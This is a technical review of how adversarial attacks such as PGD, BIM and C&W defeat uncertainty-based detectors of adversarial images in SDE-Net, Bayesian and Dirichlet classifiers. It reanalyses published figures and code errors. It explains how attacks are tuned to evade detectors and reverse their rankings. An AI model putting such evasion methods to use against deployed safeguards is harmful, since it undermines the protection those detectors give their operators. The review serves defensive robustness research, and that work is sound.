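On SVHN, SDE-Net's performance declined rapidly under PGD even with the noisy training, although the same model had separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 97.8%, the best of the seven. Only the deep ensemble avoided the rapid decline. Kong and colleagues offer one sentence of explanation: "This is likely due to higher dimensionality of the data manifold in SVHN." They did not test this explanation, either by measuring the intrinsic dimension of the two datasets or by varying it while keeping other things fixed.

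The model's confidence on clean images may be a simpler explanation, because AUROC compares attacked images with clean ones. In the two-class example, the AUROC returns to 50% when the attacked margins mirror the clean margins. The attack has to raise the margins by 16 if the clean margins centre on −8, but by only 8 if they centre on −4, as they might on a harder dataset. If each step made equal progress, the detector would fail in half as many iterations on the harder dataset, whatever the input dimension.

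SVHN was the harder dataset for these networks. The softmax network misclassified 4.8% of clean SVHN images and 0.5% of clean MNIST images. Its confidence was also less reliable for detecting its ordinary mistakes, with an AUROC of 90.1% on SVHN and 94.3% on MNIST. These figures suggest that margins are typically smaller on SVHN, but Kong and colleagues do not report the margins, so this explanation is also untested.

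### What the first 40 iterations changed

The horizontal axis of the PGD plots measures two things at once. According to the supplement, the attack on MNIST used a radius of 0.3 and a step size of 2/255, while the attack on SVHN used a radius of 16/255 and a step size of 0.4/255. Starting from the clean image, the smallest number of steps that takes a pixel to the edge of the allowed region is:

$$\text{MNIST: } \left\lceil \frac{0.3}{2/255} \right\rceil = \lceil 38.25 \rceil = 39, \qquad \text{SVHN: } \frac{16/255}{0.4/255} = 40$$

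On either dataset, a pixel can move by at most about a quarter of the radius in 10 steps and about half in 20. The plots show the effect of further optimisation at a fixed maximum perturbation size only after about 40 iterations.

The baselines' figure of 70% comes from iteration 60, which is 21 steps past the edge on MNIST. Kong and colleagues don't report an AUROC for iteration 39, so we can't tell how much of the fall happened while the perturbation was growing and how much happened afterwards. As with BIM-B, the perturbation's size alone probably doesn't explain the fall, because the larger FGSM perturbations on MNIST were easy to detect.

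Coarser attack steps do not explain why most of the detectors failed sooner on SVHN than on MNIST. Each step covered about the same share of the radius, 2.5% on SVHN and 2.6% on MNIST, and each SVHN step moved a pixel only a fifth as far as on MNIST. The largest possible perturbation was also smaller on SVHN, even though an SVHN image has almost four times as many values to change. Its straight-line length was 3.5 on SVHN (16/255 × √3072) and 8.4 on MNIST (0.3 × √784).

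Because the step size matters this much, iteration counts from different papers are not comparable. The table converts several attacks into the number of steps that a pixel needs to reach the edge from a clean start:

| Attack | Radius | Step size | Steps to the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 2/255 | 39 |
| Kong and colleagues, SVHN | 16/255 | 0.4/255 | 40 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 30 |
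| Doldo and colleagues, ImageNet | 4/255 | 1/255 | 4 |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.025 | 4 |

Three iterations can cover three quarters of the perturbation radius in Doldo and colleagues' attack, whereas the attacks on SDE-Net needed about 30 to go as far. A ten-step attack with large steps can therefore do more damage than a 30-step attack with small ones, so an AUROC "after 60 iterations" means little without the radius and step size.

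### Settings that remain unknown

The 39-step and 40-step figures assume that PGD began at the clean image. Kong and colleagues say they used the default settings of Mądry and colleagues, who began at a random point. But the supplement gives an MNIST step of 2/255, or about 0.008, whereas Mądry and colleagues used 0.01, so Kong and colleagues did not use every default. Neither their paper nor its supplement mentions random starts.

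With a random start, a pixel is on average half a radius away from its clean value before the first step, so the perturbation is already sizable. A pixel that starts on the wrong side may have to cross the whole allowed interval, which takes up to 77 steps on MNIST or 80 on SVHN. The average distance to the edge the attack pushes it toward is still one radius, or about 40 steps. The early iterations would then mostly turn a random perturbation into a directed one, and some pixels could still be moving toward the edge at iteration 60.

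The scale of the pixel values is also unclear. Many image classifiers shift and rescale their inputs before the first layer, and a radius of 0.3 is a smaller change on a scale from −1 to 1 than on a scale from 0 to 1. Neither question is easy to settle from the public code, because a copy of the instructions that Kong and colleagues released with it has commands for training the models and testing them on unfamiliar datasets, but none for running FGSM or PGD.

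A more serious gap concerns the models' randomness. MC dropout, the two Bayesian networks and SDE-Net can give different outputs for the same image on different passes. If the attacker computes each gradient from a single pass, the gradient comes from one random version of the model, while the detector averages over many. *Adversarial Examples Detection with Bayesian Neural Network* (2021) describes ordinary PGD as too weak against a Bayesian network for this reason, and its tests estimate each gradient from several passes.

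*How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks* (2022) measured the effect on classification accuracy. It ran 100 PGD iterations against a Bayesian network on Fashion-MNIST and dropout networks on CIFAR-10, drawing new random versions of the model at every iteration. The attack sampled 100 versions in total when it drew one per iteration, and 500 when it drew five. Drawing more versions per iteration made the attack stronger, even though the single-version run had already sampled 100.

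Kong and colleagues do not say whether their attack averaged over several passes. If it did not, the random models looked more robust than they were, and SDE-Net's 80% on MNIST is the figure most open to doubt. The overall decline is less doubtful, because the softmax baseline has no randomness and still fell below 70% with the others. A stronger attack on the random models would probably have made their decline steeper.

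SDE-Net's results on SVHN may also not reproduce reliably. *SDE Net (Keras)*, an independent version of the model for another software library, includes results from one run of the original code. In that run, SDE-Net's AUROC for unfamiliar images was 99.8% on MNIST, in line with the paper. On SVHN it was 94.3%, no better than the ordinary network's 94.4% in the same comparison and close to what Kong and colleagues report for SDE-Net without its noisy training. A single run is not enough to overturn the paper's average over five, and this one did not include an attack.

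### Later counts

No later study seems to have measured these curves again with the same detectors. In 2024, Feng and colleagues compared Bayesian detectors under FGSM and PGD. Their comparison shows that iterative attacks do more harm, but not how many iterations it takes for the harm to begin. Researchers who varied the number of steps mostly tested a different kind of detector or attack.

The closest match is *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022), which tested three adversarially trained detectors that distinguish CIFAR-10 images from other kinds of images. In this score attack, the attacker tried to make familiar images look unfamiliar, unfamiliar images look familiar, or both. The paper plots AUROC at 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 PGD steps. Ten steps were enough to measure HAT and OSAD, and AUROC had stabilised for all three detectors by 50.

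The third detector, ATD, had an AUROC of 94.3% without an attack and 69.3% when 100 steps of PGD altered both kinds of image at a radius of 8/255. AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, lowered this only to 68.8%. The damage to these detectors was large but soon levelled off. This does not show that the SDE-Net baselines would also have levelled off by 50 steps, because those baselines had no adversarial training and faced a different objective.

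Detectors that examine a network's internal behaviour can work better when an attack runs for more iterations. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct the classifier's internal representations, then looked for unusual results. On CIFAR-10, PGD attacks with more iterations were easier to detect. The paper leaves the explanation to future work, but reports that an earlier detector based on the odds of the predicted classes was also less effective against weaker attacks.

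Zhou and Patel describe a similar pattern for PGD and its variants. Their detector measures the unusually linear response that repeated gradient steps produce, and more iterations at a suitable fixed radius make the response more linear. A short attack perturbs the input less and produces less of this linearity, and FGSM produces hardly any. So the iterations that make a wrong prediction more confident can also make the attack easier to detect with a method that does not rely on confidence.

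*Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System* (2024) complicates this division. It ran C&W for between 10 and 10,000 optimisation steps against a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. LID and MD, which use distances between hidden features, became notably worse with more steps. LiBRe and KDBU, which use Bayesian uncertainty, were instead weak against attacks with few steps.

That does not reverse the SDE-Net result, because C&W uses its additional steps to look for a smaller change to the input once the target class has the required lead. A longer run can therefore shrink the change without raising the model's confidence in the target class. For PGD, the same comparison varied the radius from 1/255 to 16/255, with a step size of a quarter of the radius, so it does not extend Kong and colleagues' curves.

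## How far do other uncertainty measures fall under iterative attack?

Kong and colleagues probably thresholded only the probability of the predicted class. Entropy, mutual information and the spread of a Dirichlet distribution use more of what a model computes, so one of them might have remained effective for longer. Two broader comparisons, from 2020 and 2024, found that these scores also fail under PGD on most models and datasets, often assigning lower uncertainty to attacked inputs than to clean ones. The largest networks tested were VGG16 and ResNet-18, and neither comparison included vision transformers.

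### Four Bayesian methods after 40 steps

Feng and colleagues scored inputs by total uncertainty and compared four ways of approximating a Bayesian network's posterior: HMC, MC dropout, variational inference over the weights, and function-space variational inference. The Bayes by Backprop baseline in the SDE-Net experiment also used variational inference over the weights. Function-space variational inference instead fits a distribution over the functions that a network computes, and was then the state of the art for uncertainty estimates in computer vision.

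The experiments used a four-layer convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, where HMC would have needed too much computation. The attack radii were 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and PGD ran for 40 iterations. The table gives average selective accuracy on test sets that were half clean and half attacked. A random detector scores about 50% and the worst possible one about 15%.

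| Dataset | Method | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST | MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| MNIST | Variational, weights | 75.0% | 35.3% | 20.3% |
| MNIST | Variational, functions | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, weights | 62.0% | 30.7% | 24.9% |
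| Fashion-MNIST | Variational, functions | 69.6% | 30.9% | 24.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, weights | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, functions | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

The PGD column comes from a label attack, which does not target uncertainty. It still pushed ten of the eleven scores below 50%, so the detector tended to reject clean images before attacked ones. Under FGSM, the attacked images did not become less uncertain than the clean ones.

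The size of the perturbation alone does not explain why scores fall under attack. Feng and colleagues also mixed clean images with noisy ones, using Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the attack radius. This noise moves an image about as far in straight-line distance as the attack can, but every score in that test was at least 97.9%. The networks classified most of the noisy images correctly, and their uncertainty was lower on those than on the images they misclassified.

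In the errors that passed the detector, the model gave the true class almost no probability. For MC dropout on CIFAR-10 under PGD, the inputs that the detector kept had an average cross-entropy loss of 10.64 nats. About 77% of those inputs were misclassified, and the correct predictions added almost nothing to the loss, so the average loss per error was about 10.64 / 0.77, or 13.8 nats. That corresponds to a probability of about one in a million on the true class.

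The real probability may have been even lower. A loss function in Feng and colleagues' appendix adds 0.000001 to each probability before taking the logarithm, which caps the loss at 13.8 nats. If the benchmark also added this constant, the typical error had reached the cap.

### Failed attacks raise the FGSM scores

FGSM left many more images correctly classified than PGD did, and selective accuracy counts each of them as a success for the detector. For function-space inference on MNIST, the model still classified 41.9% of the FGSM images correctly, compared with 0.6% of the PGD images. The resulting FGSM score of 88.5% exceeds the 87.5% that Feng and colleagues give as the maximum for an ideal detector, because that maximum assumes every attack succeeds.

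The classifier's accuracy gives a fairer reference point. A detector that rejects inputs at random leaves accuracy unchanged, so its score on a half-and-half test set is:

$$B = \frac{a_{\text{clean}} + a_{\text{attacked}}}{2}$$

Here a_clean and a_attacked are the accuracies on the two halves. For function-space inference on CIFAR-10, they were 93.5% and 43.9% under FGSM, which gives B = 68.7%. The detector scored 85.2%, which is 16.5 points better than random rejection. Comparing its score with 50% would overstate this margin as 35 points. Under PGD, the attacked accuracy was 5.2%, B was 49.3%, and the detector scored 28.5 points below B.

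Applying the same calculation to all eleven rows reduces the apparent success against FGSM, but the reversal under PGD remains. FGSM scores were 9 to 29 points above random rejection. PGD scores were 2 to 30 points below it, except for HMC on MNIST, which was 13 points above.

Even the corrected figures overstate how well the detectors catch attacks, because selective accuracy also rises when a detector rejects an ordinary mistake on a clean image. On clean CIFAR-10 images alone, MC dropout raised the average from 94.1% to 99.4% by rejecting such mistakes. Some of the advantage under FGSM may therefore come from rejecting these mistakes rather than detecting attacks. The same effect also raised the PGD scores, but they still fell below random rejection.

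A separate test by Feng and colleagues avoids the problem of failed attacks. They mixed familiar images with unfamiliar ones from another dataset and attacked only the unfamiliar images, this time with a score attack that lowered the classifier's uncertainty about them. A CIFAR-10 classifier has no correct label for an SVHN photograph, so any prediction counts as an error, whether or not the attack changes it.

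With MC dropout on CIFAR-10, the score was 77.5% without an attack and 75.3% after one FGSM step, but it fell to 15.3% after 40 PGD steps, an almost complete reversal of the ranking. The other two methods gave almost the same results.

On Fashion-MNIST, with MNIST digits as the unfamiliar images, a single step of FGSM lowered the score for function-space inference from 76.8% to 28.9% and the score for MC dropout from 77.1% to 40.5%. These two scores suggest that FGSM sometimes reversed the ranking, although Feng and colleagues describe it as too weak to do so.

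### The HMC exception

HMC, the gold standard for approximating the posterior, was the only method to score above chance under PGD, with 63.2% on MNIST. It also scored highest on Fashion-MNIST, but its 47.7% was slightly worse than random rejection. When Feng and colleagues attacked unfamiliar images, HMC scored about 47% and 45% on the two datasets, while the approximate methods scored between 15% and 21%. A better approximation to the posterior therefore seems to make detection more robust, but not enough to make a usable detector.

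The exception is hard to interpret because the training details do not quite match the results. The appendix reports about 96% accuracy for an HMC network trained on 10,000 MNIST images, with the first 100 samples discarded and another 100 kept, but the main results list HMC's clean accuracy as 99.3%. The chain is also short for sampling a neural network's weights, so these results may not show how the true posterior would behave.

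The three approximate methods differ little. Feng and colleagues conclude that function-space inference is more robust than the other two on ResNet-18, but on CIFAR-10, MC dropout scored highest under PGD, and all three scores were within half a point of each other under PGD+.

### What attacking the score adds

PGD+, which adds 40 steps that lower the uncertainty, reduced nine of the eleven scores, but its extra effect depended on how far the label attack had already lowered them. On CIFAR-10, the scores were already near 20%, and PGD+ lowered none of them by more than about three points. On MNIST, the score for function-space inference fell from 38.8% to 17.5%, while the score for MC dropout rose from 24.6% to 27.3%.

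One possible reason for the larger drops is that the label attack's loss depends only on the probability of the true class. Once that probability is negligible, concentrating the rest on one of two plausible wrong classes barely improves the loss, so the probability can stay split between them and keep the entropy high. A score attack's objective does improve when the probability concentrates on one class. Feng and colleagues do not test this explanation.

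The table shows that an attacker usually does not need to know which score the detector uses. On CIFAR-10, ordinary PGD caused nearly all of the drop in detection performance, so hiding the detector or changing its threshold would have given little protection.

### Dirichlet-based models

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* tested four Dirichlet-based models, which learn the parameters of the distribution in different ways:

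- PriorNet is the prior network of Malinin and Gales.
- PostNet estimates how densely the training data surround an input in the network's internal representation.
- DDNet learns to reproduce the range of predictions made by an ensemble.
- EvNet uses evidential deep learning, which minimises the expected squared error between the label and probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution.

The main score was differential entropy, which is high when the Dirichlet distribution is spread out. The figures below are AUC-PR values from the October 2020 preprint. The 2021 conference version, *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, also concludes that these models' uncertainty estimates are not robust for detecting adversarial examples.

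The radii run from 0.1 to 4.0. The preprint considers both the maximum norm and straight-line distance (ℓ2), but the results evidently use ℓ2, because all four models still classified about 90% or more of the attacked MNIST images correctly at a radius of 1. Under the maximum norm, that radius would let the attacker replace an image with any other.

#### The lowest possible score

The tests included two tabular datasets, Segment and Sensorless Drive. Segment uses 18 numbers to describe each small region of an outdoor image, such as a patch of brick, grass or cement. Sensorless Drive has 49 measurements of the current in an electric motor. At the largest radius on Segment, PriorNet, DDNet and EvNet had AUC-PR scores of 31.5%, 30.8% and 31.1%.

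A score of 31% may look like weak detection, but it is almost the lowest that AUC-PR allows on a balanced test set. Suppose that there are N clean and N attacked inputs and that every clean input has a higher uncertainty score than every attacked one. As the threshold falls, the detector first flags all N clean inputs, so precision and recall are both zero. It then starts to flag attacked inputs. When it has caught a share r of them, it has flagged N + rN inputs in total, of which rN are attacked, so precision is r/(1 + r). The area under the curve is:

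$$\int_0^1 \frac{r}{1+r}\,dr = 1 - \ln 2 \approx 30.7\%$$

A fall from 50% to 31% in AUC-PR is therefore about as complete as a fall from 50% to 0% in AUROC. The lowest possible AUC-PR also depends on the share of inputs that are attacked. If only 10% of the test set were attacked, the same reversed ranking would score about 5%, and random guessing 10%.

In the tests with scores near 31%, almost every attacked input had lower uncertainty than almost every clean one. This is worse for the detector than the preprint's description, in which PGD inputs seem to have about the same uncertainty as the originals. Similar uncertainty would give a score near 50%.

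#### Detection compared with accuracy

Setting DDNet's detection scores beside its accuracy under the same attacks shows where the reversal begins.

| Radius | MNIST accuracy | MNIST AUC-PR | Segment accuracy | Segment AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 53.4% | 90.8% | 76.1% |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 57.1% | 45.7% | 83.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.5% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 45.4% |
| 1.0 | 91.6% | 83.9% | 0.0% | 32.4% |
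| 2.0 | 48.8% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 30.8% |
| 4.0 | 0.2% | 86.3% | 0.0% | 30.8% |

Detection was best on both datasets when slightly less than half of the attacked inputs were still classified correctly. Similarly, AUROC in the two-class example was highest when the attacked margins were spread evenly around zero. The table stops soon after the peak for MNIST, but continues for Segment until the ranking is almost fully reversed. Detection failed much sooner on Segment's 18-value inputs than on MNIST's 784-value images, which does not fit easily with an explanation based on dimension.

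The other models' detection scores did not all peak at the same classification accuracy. PriorNet's best detection score on MNIST was 97.1%, at a radius of 0.5, where it still classified 97.4% of the attacked images correctly, so nearly all the attacks it detected had failed. At a radius of 4.0, its accuracy was 4.8% and its detection score was 82.9%, which is lower but still useful.

None of the four models detected PGD attacks well on CIFAR-10 at any radius. PostNet had the highest score, 66.9% at a radius of 0.2, but fell to 31.2% at a radius of 4.0. DDNet fell to 31.4% and PriorNet to 35.4%. EvNet never scored above 50%, but its lowest score, 42.5%, was higher than those of the other models.

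#### FGSM at equal success and equal size

The preprint also covers enough radii to compare FGSM and PGD attacks that succeeded about equally often, and in these comparisons PGD had much lower detection scores. With PostNet on CIFAR-10, FGSM at a radius of 4.0 left accuracy at 15.6%, with a detection score of 73.8%. PGD left accuracy at 13.2% with a radius of only 0.5, and its detection score was 42.1%. With EvNet, accuracy was 13.4% under FGSM and 11.5% under PGD, and the detection scores were 72.5% and 46.3%.

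The FGSM perturbations in these pairs were eight times as large as the PGD ones, which might have made them easier to detect. But when both attacks used a radius of 4.0, PGD still lowered PostNet's detection score further, to 31.2%. FGSM was easier to detect when the attacks were matched on success or on size, so its more frequent failures don't fully explain its higher detection scores on CIFAR-10.

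A single step was enough to defeat some models on the tabular data. At a radius of 4.0 on Segment, FGSM lowered the detection scores of DDNet and PriorNet to 31.6% and 32.4%, almost as low as PGD did. A reversal therefore takes only one step if the gradient at the clean input already points far into a region where the model is confidently wrong.

PostNet behaved differently on these datasets. On Segment, its score under PGD fell from 95.6% to 42.3% as the radius grew to 1.0, then recovered to 82.7% at 4.0. On Sensorless Drive, its score ended at 99.0%. According to the preprint, PostNet's density estimate may explain its better scores at large perturbations on tabular data. A density estimate can identify an input very far from the training data, even if the classifier is confident about it. The density estimate did not help against large perturbations on CIFAR-10.

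#### Attacks on the Dirichlet score itself

The preprint also used PGD to change the differential entropy directly. The models had to separate CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar SVHN images while the attacker made the CIFAR-10 images look unfamiliar. DDNet's AUROC fell from 87.0% without an attack to 29.3% at radius 0.5 and 0.4% at radius 4.0. EvNet's fell from 88.0% to 4.2% over the same range.

Lowering the uncertainty of the SVHN images instead was just as effective against DDNet, reducing its AUROC to 0.1%. EvNet and PostNet did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 24.0% and 19.4%.

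### Can a different formula rescue the detector?

Feng and colleagues found no evidence that detectors do better when they use epistemic uncertainty alone. In the Dirichlet tests, mutual information was no better than differential entropy for most models. At a radius of 4.0 on CIFAR-10, DDNet scored 31.3% with mutual information and 31.4% with differential entropy, and PriorNet's two scores were equally close.

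PostNet is an apparent exception. With mutual information, its CIFAR-10 score under PGD rose to 80.7% at the largest radius, while differential entropy gave 31.2%. The preprint nevertheless concludes that no Dirichlet-based model can detect PGD label attacks with any of the measures, and there is a reason to doubt the exception. If a Dirichlet distribution over K classes has parameters with a large sum α₀, its mutual information is approximately:

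$$I \approx \frac{K-1}{2\alpha_0}$$

Ranking inputs by mutual information should then give nearly the same result as ranking them by low α₀. But the detector scored 31.2% when it used α₀ on the same attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the high score for mutual information. Rounding error is one possible cause of that high score, because the exact formula subtracts nearly equal numbers when α₀ is large.

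Schweighofer and colleagues derive a wider choice of measures from the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model that generated the data. The true model is unknown, so they replace it with one particular model, the averaged prediction, or every plausible model in turn. The same three options exist for the model that makes the prediction, which gives nine measures of total uncertainty, including the usual entropy of the averaged prediction.

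Some of these measures react much more strongly to disagreement between models than mutual information, the usual epistemic term, does. If nine of ten models give a wrong class a probability of 99.9% and the tenth gives it 0.1%, mutual information is 0.46 bits. If the detector instead averages the divergence between every pair of models, the epistemic term is 1.79 bits, because the divergence is very large when two models confidently contradict each other. The stronger reaction helps detection only if attacked inputs cause such disagreements more often than clean ones do, since the measure magnifies both.

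If the tenth model also agrees with the other nine, both epistemic terms fall to zero, and the total uncertainty falls to 0.01 bits. A label attack on the averaged prediction favors this outcome because it increases the attack's loss. In a two-class problem, the tenth model keeps the average probability of the true class at about 10%, which gives a loss of 2.3 nats. Changing that model's prediction lowers the probability to 0.1% and raises the loss to 6.9 nats. PGD can therefore eliminate the disagreement that an epistemic detector relies on by maximizing this loss alone.

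## Why do some studies find that uncertainty rises under attack?

Five studies from 2017 and 2018 reported that a model's uncertainty rises on attacked images, or at least helps to detect them. Most of the favourable results came from one-step attacks, or from longer attacks that ended before the model became confident in the wrong class. Two results need other explanations. One came from code that contained errors, in an experiment on photographs of cats and dogs, and the other came from a prior network that had been trained on attacked images.

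### What the five studies measured

*Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (Li and Gal, 2017) and *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae, 2017) used only MNIST. Feinman and colleagues added CIFAR-10, which Malinin and Gales also used. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (Smith and Gal, 2018) used larger photographs of cats and dogs. Two of the studies included the momentum iterative method (MIM), a version of BIM that adds part of the earlier gradients to each new one.

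| Study | Images | Main attacks | Uncertainty score | Detection measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gal | MNIST | FGSM up to 0.5; 40 targeted steps of 0.01 | Entropy, 10 passes | None |
| Rawat and colleagues | MNIST | FGSM | Entropy, mutual information and variation ratio, 100 passes | None |
| Feinman and colleagues | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, BIM, C&W | Dropout variance, 50 passes | AUROC, with a density score added |
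| Smith and Gal | Cats and dogs | FGSM, BIM and MIM at 5/255 and 10/255 | Entropy and mutual information, 20 passes | AUROC |
| Malinin and Gales | CIFAR-10 | FGSM; ten steps of BIM or MIM | Entropy or mutual information | AUROC and joint success rate |

Li and Gal compared an ordinary network with dropout networks trained to understate uncertainty less. Under FGSM with a step of 0.2, the ordinary network confidently mislabeled a digit that still looked like a 7. The dropout networks also made errors, but their entropy kept rising as the step grew. In a second test, Li and Gal used an attack designed to make the networks classify all nonzero digits as 0, and the dropout networks' uncertainty was still fairly high after 40 steps.

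Rawat and colleagues attacked four kinds of Bayesian network. They measured entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of passes that disagree with the most common prediction. All three scores rose with the size of the FGSM step. Random noise had a similar effect, so they suggested that the networks treat attacked images as lying away from the training data.

Feinman and colleagues reported an AUROC of 90% or more in some cases, but their detector combined dropout variance with an estimate of training-data density. The combination matters most for BIM-B, the version of BIM that keeps iterating after the input is misclassified. On CIFAR-10, BIM-B nearly always lowered the density estimate but rarely raised the variance. A high AUROC for the combined detector therefore doesn't show that dropout variance detected the attack.

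Malinin and Gales compared a plain network, MC dropout and two prior networks. They set the detector's threshold so that the joint success rate (the share of attacks that change the label and pass the detector) equalled the share of clean images rejected. At that threshold, the plain network and MC dropout both detected FGSM, but more than 90% of BIM and MIM attacks succeeded against them even at small radii. The detector also rejected more than 90% of clean images, so its ranking was almost completely reversed, with clean images generally rated more uncertain than attacked ones.

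The standard prior network did slightly better, with a joint success rate that peaked at 80%. Only the second prior network, whose training included FGSM images, resisted the iterative attacks, with a peak of 15%. The study's favourable conclusion therefore rests largely on a model trained partly on attacked images. For the other three models, both iterative attacks produced images with lower uncertainty than clean ones, as later studies also found.

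### The case for mutual information

Smith and Gal expected mutual information to detect adversarial examples better than entropy does, because it should not flag ordinary but ambiguous images, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7.

They tested this idea by blending pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. Averaging the pixels superimposes the two digits, producing an image that resembles no real digit. Blending them inside an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, produces a plausible shape halfway between the two. Entropy rose along both kinds of blend, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the pixel averages. This supports mutual information as a measure of distance from real digits, but the blends were not designed to exploit the model, as an attack would be.

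The same study shows that the variance score used by Feinman and colleagues is an approximation to mutual information. If p_ij is the probability that pass i gives to class j, replacing the logarithm with the first term of its series gives, in nats:

$$I \approx \sum_j \mathrm{Var}_i\left(p_{ij}\right)$$

For two models that predict 90/10 and 10/90, the variance is 0.16 for each class, so the approximation gives a mutual information of 0.32 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.37. Variance and mutual information should therefore respond to attacks in similar ways.

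Smith and Gal fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the cat and dog images, using dropout only before its last layer. The table shows their results at a radius of 5/255.

| Attack | Labels changed | AUROC with entropy | AUROC with mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.3% | 42.6% | 55.7% |
| BIM | 90.0% | 7.1% | 72.8% |
| MIM | 91.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% |

These results are odd because the iterative attacks made the model far more confident by one measure and less confident by the other. Mutual information also detected these attacks more easily than it detected FGSM, whereas Feinman and colleagues found that dropout variance failed badly under BIM-B. The datasets and networks differ, but an experimental error could also produce this pattern.

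### Three errors in the cats-and-dogs code

Feng and colleagues examined the public code for this experiment in 2024 and found three errors.

#### Wrongly clipped noisy images

The detector had to separate attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. The noisy images were a sensible control because they show whether a detector reacts to any disturbance or only to attacks. But the code clipped them to values between 0 and 1 when their pixels were on a scale of 0 to 255. Nearly every pixel became 0 or 1, so the images lost most of their content and looked very similar. The model's mutual information on them was very small.

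These images counted as examples that the detector should accept, so their low scores made it look successful. The AUROC against a mixture is a weighted average of the AUROCs against its parts:

$$A = w\,A_{\text{noisy}} + (1 - w)\,A_{\text{clean}}$$

Suppose w, the share of noisy images in the mixture, is one half and every attacked image has higher mutual information than every noisy one. The reported 72.8% for BIM would then require an AUROC of only 45.6% against real clean photographs, which is worse than guessing. These assumptions are extreme, but they show how a control group can produce a good score by itself.

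The noisy images cannot explain the entropy result in the same way. If half the mixture was clean, an overall AUROC of 7.1% means the AUROC against clean photographs was at most 14.2%, whatever it was against the noisy ones. Even the uncorrected results were a strong sign that BIM had made the dropout model more confident.

#### Leaked batch statistics

A ResNet's batch-normalisation layers rescale internal features using the mean and variance of the current batch of images during training. At test time, they should use fixed averages from training instead. The code left them in training mode during testing, probably because the same software switch keeps dropout active, which MC dropout needs.

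The code processed clean, noisy and attacked images in separate batches, so each image's score depended on the others in its batch. The detector could therefore benefit from differences between whole batches, which would not exist if a single attacked image arrived among ordinary ones. The errors also interacted. When Feng and colleagues corrected the batch normalisation but left the faulty clipping, the misleading effect of the noisy images grew.

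#### Softmax applied twice

Standard attack software takes logits as input and applies softmax to them. A Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. If the software applies softmax again, even a prediction of 100% to 0% becomes 73% to 27%. Feng and colleagues say this flattening weakens the attack.

It can do so with many classes, but it should have mattered little here, because there were only two. Write P for the model's probability of the true class. The correct loss and the faulty loss are:

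$$L = -\log P, \qquad L' = \log\left(1 + e^{1 - 2P}\right)$$

The loss with the second softmax and the loss without it both increase whenever P decreases, so their gradients have the same sign at every pixel. FGSM and BIM use only that sign, and MIM rescales each gradient before adding it to the earlier ones. The second softmax would therefore not have changed these attacks unless rounding turned gradients into zeros or the code averaged gradients from separate passes. BIM and MIM also succeeded about 90% of the time, which suggests that they were not badly weakened. The clipping and the batch statistics are better explanations for the favourable AUROC.

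#### Results after correction

With all three errors fixed, Feng and colleagues ran ten PGD steps at a radius of 10/255. As the detector rejected more images, accuracy on the remaining images stayed flat or fell, so detection was no better than random. Epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. They did not publish a corrected AUROC, so it is unknown how much it changed from 72.8%.

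They also ran the attack for 40 steps, which made the detector reject even more clean images relative to attacked ones. Some gradients shrank during that attack, so they designed another that first attacks the network with dropout switched off, then runs 40 steps to lower the uncertainty of the full dropout model. This attack reduced accuracy to 2% and again fooled the detector.

One later result gives mutual information some relative support. Schweighofer and colleagues found that epistemic measures did worse than total and aleatoric ones under FGSM, but best under PGD. However, the best of several measures may still be a poor detector. For example, if entropy scored 20% and mutual information scored 45%, mutual information would rank inputs better, but both would do worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

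### Carlini and Wagner's test of dropout uncertainty

By then, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had already attacked the dropout detector from Feinman and colleagues directly, as one of ten detection methods they tested in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They began with an attacker who does not know a detector exists. On MNIST, dropout uncertainty caught 96% of examples made with FGSM or JSMA, an attack that changes only a few pixels, and 75% of those made with the stronger C&W attack.

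Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and wrote a new loss for fooling the classifier and passing the detector at once. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The choice of loss was crucial, and they warn that the most obvious one often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

On CIFAR-10, none of the ten methods forced the attacker to make a visible change to the image. On MNIST, some required slightly larger distortions. Carlini and Wagner therefore caution against testing a defence on MNIST alone. Li and Gal tested only on MNIST, as did Rawat and colleagues.

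Later papers describe this result differently. Smith and Gal call dropout a partial exception to the failure of the other methods, Malinin and Gales describe it as harder to break than the rest, and Feng and colleagues call it broken. These descriptions are compatible if the detector made attacks harder without preventing them, which is not enough for a security system.

### Did the attacks end near the decision boundary?

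Entropy is highest where two classes are equally likely, so an attack that stops there will raise it, which explains much of the disagreement between studies. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that tried different attacks on the same model. In Feinman and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, dropout variance usually rose when BIM stopped at the first error but rarely when it continued. Malinin and Gales could detect FGSM with plain and dropout networks, but detection failed after ten steps of BIM.

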